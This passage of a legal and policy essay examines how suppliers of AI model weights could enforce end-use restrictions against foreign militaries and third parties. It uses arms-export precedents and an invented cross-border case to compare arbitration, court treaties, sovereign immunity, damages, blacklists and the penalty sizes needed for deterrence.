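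Jürgen Grässlin, a German peace campaigner, filed a criminal complaint in 2010 after hearing from an insider. The trial in Stuttgart began eight years later. In February 2019 the court convicted two former employees, who received suspended sentences, and acquitted three other defendants, including former managers. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the convictions in March 2021 and made the company forfeit more than €3 million of its income from the sales.

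The most important holding for other exporters was that the end-use certificates didn't form part of the export permits. The permits allowed exports to Mexico, and the certificates were only information that the officials had relied on. The employees were therefore not guilty of exporting weapons of war without a permit, the more serious offence under Germany's law on such weapons. They were guilty under the general foreign trade law, because it treats a permit obtained with false information as no permit at all.

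Under this reasoning, the two employees were liable because the certificates were false when the company used them, which leaves a large gap. If Mexico had signed an honest certificate and moved the rifles to Guerrero two years later, an exporter that knew nothing about the plan would have committed no offence and, in practice, a German court couldn't have punished the Mexican officials.

A government that licenses exports of model weights can close part of the gap by making the end-use assurance a condition of the permit. It could also require the exporter to report any change of use it discovers. The shipping company's supplier would then have to report what it discovered about the navy, even though it has a strong reason to say nothing.

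The people whom police shot with the rifles had no claim in this case. Because it was a prosecution, the forfeited money went to the German state. The rifles stayed in Mexico. German law gives outsiders few other ways to object. Ley (2026) writes in *Unter Kontrolle* that Germany is the world's fifth-largest arms exporter, yet its parliament has no say over export permits and courts can rarely review them. She would like parliament and the courts to have more control.

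### Mortar rounds in Sudan

In November 2024 fighters allied with Sudan's army captured a convoy in Darfur. They said it was carrying supplies to the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the army, and they filmed crates of 81-millimetre mortar rounds. The French broadcaster France 24 traced the markings to a Bulgarian manufacturer. The European Union has banned arms sales to Sudan since 1994.

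Bulgaria told United Nations investigators that it had exported rounds with matching numbers to the United Arab Emirates in 2019. Buyers of Bulgarian arms normally promise to ask permission before re-exporting them, and Bulgaria said nobody had asked. The Emirates denied supplying the Rapid Support Forces. By the end of April 2025, the case had led to a UN inquiry and considerable publicity, but no public penalty.

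Bulgaria could trace the rounds as far as it did only because they had numbers stamped on them and someone had filmed them. The numbers showed where the rounds started and where they ended up, but not who had moved them in between. The test for a model's origin described earlier would leave a supplier in a similar position. It might prove that the navy's software contains the route-planning model without showing whether the shipping company, one of its employees or a thief handed it over.

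Ammunition also reaches banned destinations through private buyers. The Insider cites a Swiss newspaper's finding in November 2026 that Russia had obtained at least 110,000 Swiss-made precision cartridges since the invasion began, despite an export ban dating from 2014. Swiss law had required a no-re-export promise from foreign governments and companies working for them, but not from private recipients such as arms dealers. Keystone-SDA's *More caution when exporting weapons to a private company* reports that Swiss officials now make private buyers of small arms and ammunition declare in writing where they will resell them. That would let Switzerland refuse further orders from a dealer who lied, but it would do little about cartridges already resold.

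### Fuel, spare parts and serial numbers

Fighter jets need new parts and most reactors need fuel from a supplier, but model weights don't wear out, and the importing state can run them for as long as it has electricity and working processors. Processors eventually fail, so a state whose companies make the best chips can threaten to withhold replacements, much as a jet supplier can withhold parts. A supplying state without a chip industry would have to create that dependence another way, by granting permissions that expire or by hosting the model itself.

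The threat to refuse future sales carries over better to model weights, and may even give the supplier more leverage than it did with reactors. India used CIRUS for fifty years, but a leading AI model can fall behind within months. A navy that wants to keep up will soon need another delivery, so a refusal could hurt quickly. However, India found French fuel for Tarapur and Soviet heavy water for its other reactors, and a navy can replace a model far more easily by downloading another. Judging by the American figures, suppliers also often keep selling to customers they are investigating.

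Several of these complaints were possible because the items could be counted. An inspector can notice that a store contains 48 missiles instead of 50, and the Bulgarian rounds had numbers that matched an export record. Counting model files would not reveal a transfer, because the shipping company would still have its original after giving the navy a copy. An inspector would do better to count the processors approved to run an encrypted model, which are physical objects with serial numbers.

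Suppliers also learned about the biggest breaches without inspections. India announced its own test, and Turkish troops landed in Cyprus in full public view. When a naval headquarters uses a model to rank targets, there is no such public sign.

The Swiss refusal is probably the most encouraging precedent for weights, because it worked without spare parts, inspections or a court. Germany knew exactly what it had promised, had to ask about a particular shipment, and cared about its reputation with a neighbour. None of these conditions is specific to ammunition, so a similar recipient state would ask before giving a model to its navy if the agreement clearly covered the transfer and ministry officials remembered the agreement.

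Countries that care less about their reputation are harder to influence, so the nuclear suppliers agreed on common conditions of supply. Only a few countries could build reactors or make heavy water in quantity, so an agreement among seven governments could achieve a lot. The best closed models also come from only a few developers. But any agreement among them would have to deal with developers who publish strong models for anyone to download, since buyers could use those models instead of accepting the agreed conditions.

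## Remedies across borders, worked through one case

Alder, an invented company in state A, trains a model and keeps the weights secret. It delivers a copy to state B's defence ministry for $2 million, to help plan the army's food and fuel supplies. The licence bars the ministry from using the model to choose targets and from giving the weights to anyone else. A year later, B's army is using the model to rank targets, and an officer has given a copy to Cobalt, an arms manufacturer in state C. One of the army's strikes hits a port in state D, and Dina, who works there, loses a leg.

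Alder, A's government and Dina all have grounds to complain, but they would have to use different forums and could win different remedies. The countries are imaginary, but the treaties and court cases below are real. Where national law matters, the examples are mostly English and American.

### Choosing a court in advance

Alder could sue B's ministry in A and might well win. But a judgment from A would be of little use unless B has property there or another country will enforce it, so Alder should have considered enforcement when it wrote the licence.

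The licence can require disputes to go only to one country's courts. Under the Hague Choice of Court Convention of 2005, the chosen court must normally hear the case, and courts in other member countries must normally refuse to hear it and must generally enforce the chosen court's judgment. *HCCH Monthly Update* (2026) counts 38 states and the European Union as members. The United States signed in 2009 and China in 2017, but neither is among the members listed in HSF Kramer's *Hague 2019 judgments convention comes into force in UK* (2025).

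Without such an exclusive clause, Alder would need a newer treaty, HCCH's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019). The HCCH is the Hague Conference on Private International Law, where governments negotiate rules for cross-border lawsuits. Members of the 2019 Convention enforce each other's civil and commercial judgments without rehearing the case, as long as the dispute had a recognised link with the country whose court decided it, such as an agreement to perform the contract there. The treaty had 33 parties in March 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 1st July 2025* (2025), a record of a British ministerial statement, lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the countries that had signed but not ratified it.

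The 2019 Convention excludes intellectual property, which affects how Alder should frame its claim. The *Garcimartín-Saumier Report*, the official commentary, explains that the Convention covers a judgment about a licence if the court based it mainly on general contract law. A ruling that B broke its promise about targeting should qualify. A ruling that B misused a trade secret probably wouldn't, because the commentary defines intellectual property broadly and refers to a world trade agreement that counts secret business information as intellectual property.

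The Convention also excludes the activities of armed forces. Garcimartín and Saumier read this as covering any judgment for or against an army. Alder's contract is with a ministry, but the exclusion may still apply. Beaumont (2020) warns in *Judgments Convention* that some courts may treat even buying weapons as a military activity, although it is normally a commercial purchase. Beaumont chaired the negotiators' working group on governments, so the warning deserves some weight. A dispute about targeting looks more military than one about an unpaid invoice. The 2005 treaty has no such exclusion, and Beaumont concludes that a judgment about an arms purchase would be enforceable under it if the contract had an exclusive choice-of-court clause.

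Neither treaty would help much in an emergency. Under the 2019 Convention, an order to stop using the model while the case continues doesn't count as a judgment, so other countries needn't enforce it. A court may also refuse to enforce a final judgment that infringes its own country's security or sovereignty, and B's judges could easily find that this one does. A member state can also declare that it won't apply the Convention to cases involving its own government.

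### Why arbitration is probably better

In arbitration, the two sides agree to have private judges decide their disputes. The New York Convention of 1958 requires courts in member countries to enforce the decision, called an award, with a few exceptions, such as when the award conflicts with the enforcing country's public policy. *Contracting States* lists 172 members, including the United States, China, Russia and India. Alder is therefore much more likely to find a country that has to enforce an award than one that has to enforce a court judgment.

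Some members, including the United States, China and India, apply the treaty only to disputes that their own law regards as commercial, as *Convention done at New York June 10, 1958* (1958) permits. B could argue that a dispute about targeting is military. Alder would answer that the dispute is about a paid software licence, which seems the better argument. Describing the deal as commercial in the licence could help, though a judge wouldn't have to accept that description.

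Arbitration also lets each side avoid the other's courts, which may matter more to a defence ministry than to Alder. They could hold it in Geneva under Swiss law and keep the documents confidential. The panel could order B to stop using the model for targeting, but it could not enforce the order itself. It could not order Cobalt to do anything, because Cobalt never agreed to arbitrate.

### What sovereign immunity protects

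A state is often immune from lawsuits in another country's courts. Its property may also be immune from seizure, even after it has lost a case.

Immunity from lawsuits has an exception for commercial dealings. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the US Supreme Court said that a government's contract to buy army boots or bullets is commercial, because private companies can also contract to buy goods. A software licence is clearly commercial by the same test. An agreement to arbitrate also usually removes this immunity, at least for court proceedings about the arbitration. Alder could therefore probably get its claim heard.

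Collecting the money is harder, as the British arms supplier General Dynamics UK found with Libya. In May 2008 the company agreed to supply Libya with a military communications system for £84 million. After a dispute, an arbitration panel awarded the company £16.1 million in January 2016. In 2018 an English court gave permission to enforce the award. The parties then argued all the way to the Supreme Court about how the company had to deliver the legal papers to Libya. In 2023 the company obtained a temporary charge, which secures a debt on a building much as a mortgage does, over a house that Libya owned in London.

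Libya argued that agreeing to arbitrate wasn't the same as agreeing to lose a house. English law makes that distinction, and a state must consent in writing before a creditor can seize property the state doesn't use for commercial purposes. But Libya had signed a clause making any award "final, binding and wholly enforceable", and the Court of Appeal found in *General Dynamics United Kingdom Limited v The State of Libya* (2025) that it had consented. *United Kingdom 133* (2025) adds that the judges relied on the contract's arbitration rules too, under which both sides undertook to carry out any award without delay. The UK Supreme Court's *The State of Libya v General Dynamics United Kingdom Limited* (2025) records that Libya was refused a further appeal on June 5, 2025, more than nine years after the award.

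Alder should copy that clause and improve it. A licence that expressly waives immunity for B's property could save years of argument.

B would have to consent separately to an order to stop using the model, because under Britain's State Immunity Act of 1978 an English court can't grant an injunction against a foreign state without its written consent. Even then, the court couldn't enforce the injunction on the army's computers in B. American law also protects a foreign state's military property from seizure, which would cover the computers running the model even if B had put them in Virginia.

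### What a broken promise is worth

B paid Alder the $2 million fee, so Alder has no lost fee to recover as contract damages. Its best argument is that B used the model for targeting without paying for a licence to do so, and should now pay the price the two sides would have agreed for one.

Bitmanagement, a German company that makes 3D graphics software, brought a claim of this kind against the US Navy. The Navy was supposed to limit simultaneous users to 20 with a tracking program, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. US*. The program failed to do that, and the Navy installed the software on more than 429,000 computers. Bitmanagement sued in 2016, in an American court that hears claims against the government. That court ruled for the Navy, but an appeals court held the Navy liable in 2021, according to Justia's *Bitmanagement Software GMBH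 v. United States* (2021).

Bitmanagement sought about $85 million and was awarded $154,400, or roughly 36 cents per computer. Crowell & Moring's *Federal Circuit Affirms COFC Decision Limiting Infringement Damages to Copies of Software* (2025) explains that the trial court imagined a negotiation between the two sides and priced only the software people had used, not every copy. The appeals court upheld this in January 2025. The claim was for copyright infringement, which may not be available for weights, but a judge could use the same method to set damages for breach of a licence. The American law that allows such claims against the government provides only money, so Bitmanagement couldn't have obtained an order to stop the Navy from using the software.

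Payment based on use might suit Alder better than it suited Bitmanagement, since one copy of a model can rank thousands of targets. But only B has the logs showing how much the model was used. The judge would also have no price to start from if Alder had supplied the weights for free or had never sold a military licence.

Alder could avoid some of this by setting a fixed sum for breach in the licence. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court made Barry Beavis pay an £85 charge for overstaying the limit in a free English car park by 56 minutes, although he argued that the operator had lost nothing. The court found that the operator had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available and that the charge wasn't out of proportion to that interest. A company also has a legitimate interest in preventing its model from choosing targets. On a $2 million licence, an English court might enforce a fixed sum of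 $20 million, but probably not $1 billion.

The fixed sum may be harder to enforce abroad, because the 2019 Convention allows a court to refuse to enforce damages to the extent that they exceed the actual loss. The New York Convention has no equivalent rule, which is another reason to arbitrate, although a court could still refuse to enforce an enormous sum on public policy grounds.

### Suing Cobalt at home

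Alder has no contract with Cobalt, but it probably has a trade-secret claim, since most countries have laws similar to the US Defend Trade Secrets Act. Cobalt got the weights free from an army officer, so it would struggle to explain why it thought the transfer was allowed.

Alder should bring this claim in C from the start. A judgment from A would probably fall under the 2019 Convention's exclusion for intellectual property, and a temporary order from A wouldn't count as a judgment. A court in C can act within days if the evidence is good. Cobalt has no immunity, its servers are within the court's reach, and directors who ignore an order in their own country may face fines or prison. This is Alder's best chance of stopping anyone from using the model.

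It still might not work. Cobalt could hide a copy, or C's government could take Cobalt's side, especially if Cobalt is building something for C's army. Alder also has to find out first that Cobalt has the weights, which is easier if Cobalt sells a product that outsiders can test.

### Fines and blacklists

A's government doesn't need a foreign court to punish a breach of its export rules. Suppose those rules resemble America's, and that Alder's export permit repeated both restrictions. The government could most easily punish Alder, a company from A, even though Alder did nothing wrong. It could also fine Cobalt for taking part in an unauthorised transfer, but it would have trouble collecting. The 2019 Convention covers only civil and commercial judgments, and one test Garcimartín and Saumier give for this is whether a private person could have sought the same relief. Private people can't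 impose export fines, so C's courts wouldn't have to enforce one.

The fine might not be large anyway. The American statute caps the administrative fine for each violation at $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the authorities valued the transfer at the licence price, the cap would be $4 million per violation.

Blacklisting can do far more damage because A's government only has to control its own suppliers. In 2017 the Chinese telecoms company ZTE admitted shipping American equipment to Iran and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, part of which was suspended. In April 2018 the Commerce Department decided that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved, and banned American companies from supplying it. Within a month ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. President Trump then said he was working to get the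 company back into business. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow.

Cobalt would be in similar trouble if it depended on chips or components from A, and it might delete the weights to get off the list. If it bought everything elsewhere, it could carry on.

A's government could blacklist B's defence ministry as well, as the United States did to Myanmar's after the 2021 coup. This would be much harder to do to an ally that hosts military bases or buys a lot of weapons. A's government could also withhold deliveries to B or, if B broke a treaty, take the countermeasures that international law allows, but either step could also strain the relationship.

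### Dina's options

Dina suffered the worst injury but has the weakest legal position. She would naturally sue B in D, where she lives and where the strike happened. But the commercial exception doesn't help her, because firing missiles at a port isn't something a private company does in the course of trade.

A Second World War case shows how strong this immunity is. German troops arrested Luigi Ferrini in Italy in 1944 and deported him to forced labour. Sixty years later, Italy's highest court let him sue Germany. Germany took Italy to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2012 that Italy had to respect Germany's immunity for what its armed forces had done in Italy during the war, however serious the crimes. If D's courts ignored that ruling and awarded Dina damages, the 2019 Convention wouldn't require other countries to enforce the judgment, because the Convention doesn't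 cover the activities of armed forces.

Dina could instead sue in B, where foreign-state immunity doesn't apply. But B's law might not allow claims over military operations, and the army could say the evidence is secret.

A clause in Alder's licence naming injured people as beneficiaries would give Dina a contract claim against B's ministry, and she could argue that the ministry has no immunity because the contract was commercial. American courts might reject that argument. In *Saudi Arabia v. Nelson* (1993), Scott Nelson was recruited in the United States to work at a Saudi hospital, and he said that the police tortured him after he reported safety problems. The Supreme Court held that Saudi Arabia was immune because his claims were based on the conduct of the police, not on his recruitment. A judge could likewise decide that Dina's claim is based on a missile, not on the contract. Her position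 would be much better if the licence expressly waived B's immunity for her claim and let her use its arbitration clause.

She could also sue Alder in A. Alder has no immunity, but it forbade targeting, so she would probably have to show that it had been careless. She might succeed if Alder had learned about the targeting and kept sending updates. She should use A's courts because Alder's conduct took place there, and the 2019 Convention's rule on physical injury wouldn't require A to enforce a judgment from D. She could win the cost of her care and lost wages, but B's army would still have the model.

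This table assumes that the licence contains an arbitration clause and that A's export rules cover the weights.

| Claim | Where to bring it | What the claimant could win | Would the use stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder against B's ministry | Arbitration, then courts where B has property open to seizure | A licence fee or fixed sum, perhaps after many years | Only if B obeys |
| Alder against Cobalt | C's courts | Damages and an order to stop and delete | Probably, at Cobalt |
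| A's government against Cobalt | A's export authority | A fine, which is hard to collect, or a ban on supplies | Perhaps, if Cobalt needs goods from A |
| A's government against B | Its own export authority, or an international court if B has consented | Suspended deliveries or a ruling | Perhaps, if B needs the next delivery |
| Dina against B | B's courts, or arbitration if the licence allows it | Compensation | Probably not |
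| Dina against Alder | A's courts | Compensation, if Alder was careless | No |

### How large a penalty would have to be

B's ministry might break the licence even if it expected to lose in court, because the case might never get to court. A simple calculation shows how much this matters, using illustrative figures because nobody has measured the real ones for model weights.

Suppose using the model for targeting is worth $50 million to B. There is a 20% chance that anyone detects the breach and, if they do, a 25% chance that a remedy follows. B then suffers a penalty in only 5% of cases, because 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. If B cares only about the average result, the penalty has to satisfy

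0.05 × penalty > $50 million,

so it must exceed $1 billion, or 500 times the price of the licence.

Better detection brings the figure down quickly, and so does a better chance of a remedy:

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if a remedy follows 25% of the time | Penalty needed if a remedy follows 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| 20% | $1 billion | $500 million |
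| 40% | $500 million | $250 million |
| 80% | $250 million | $125 million |
| 100% | $200 million | $100 million |

Doubling either the chance of detection or the chance of a remedy halves the required penalty. Doubling detection might require inspectors or special hardware, which B will resist. Improving the chance of a remedy may take only a few sentences in the licence, such as a waiver of immunity and an arbitration clause, so Alder should probably start there. Even with perfect detection, the required penalty is $200 million if three out of four breaches go unpunished.

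Delay weakens the penalty as a deterrent. If B has to pay nine years later, as Libya might, and money earns 5% a year, a $1 billion penalty is equivalent to paying about $645 million today. The penalty would have to rise to about $1.55 billion to deter B as much as an immediate $1 billion penalty.

Ordinary damages are far below these amounts. General Dynamics won £16.1 million on an £84 million contract. Bitmanagement sought $85 million and got less than 0.2% of it. Even the full $85 million would deter B only if B had a more than 59% chance of having to pay it.

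Only governments have imposed losses large enough. ZTE's penalties passed a billion dollars, and the ban on supplies threatened the whole company. Withholding future deliveries can cost a state even more. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme for buying a Russian air-defence system. The Pentagon estimated that Turkish industry would lose more than $9 billion of work, but Turkey continued to take deliveries of the Russian system.

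That is a serious problem for the calculation, because Turkey acted openly and had plenty of warning. Some governments will value a military capability at far more than $50 million, particularly during a war, and the officers who break a licence don't pay the penalty themselves. Suppliers also hesitate to use their largest threats, as the United States showed when it sold arms to buyers under investigation, so a 25% chance of a remedy may be too high for an important ally.

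Alder could also try to reduce what B gains from a breach, including one that nobody discovers. If encrypted weights and approved processors made the model so awkward to use for targeting that B gained only $5 million, the required penalty would fall from $1 billion to $100 million.

Cobalt is much easier to deter. Suppose the copy is worth $5 million to it, Alder has a 40% chance of recognising the model in Cobalt's products, and C's courts grant a remedy in three cases out of four. The penalty would then have to exceed about $17 million, which a court could plausibly impose on an arms manufacturer through damages, legal costs and an order to withdraw a product.
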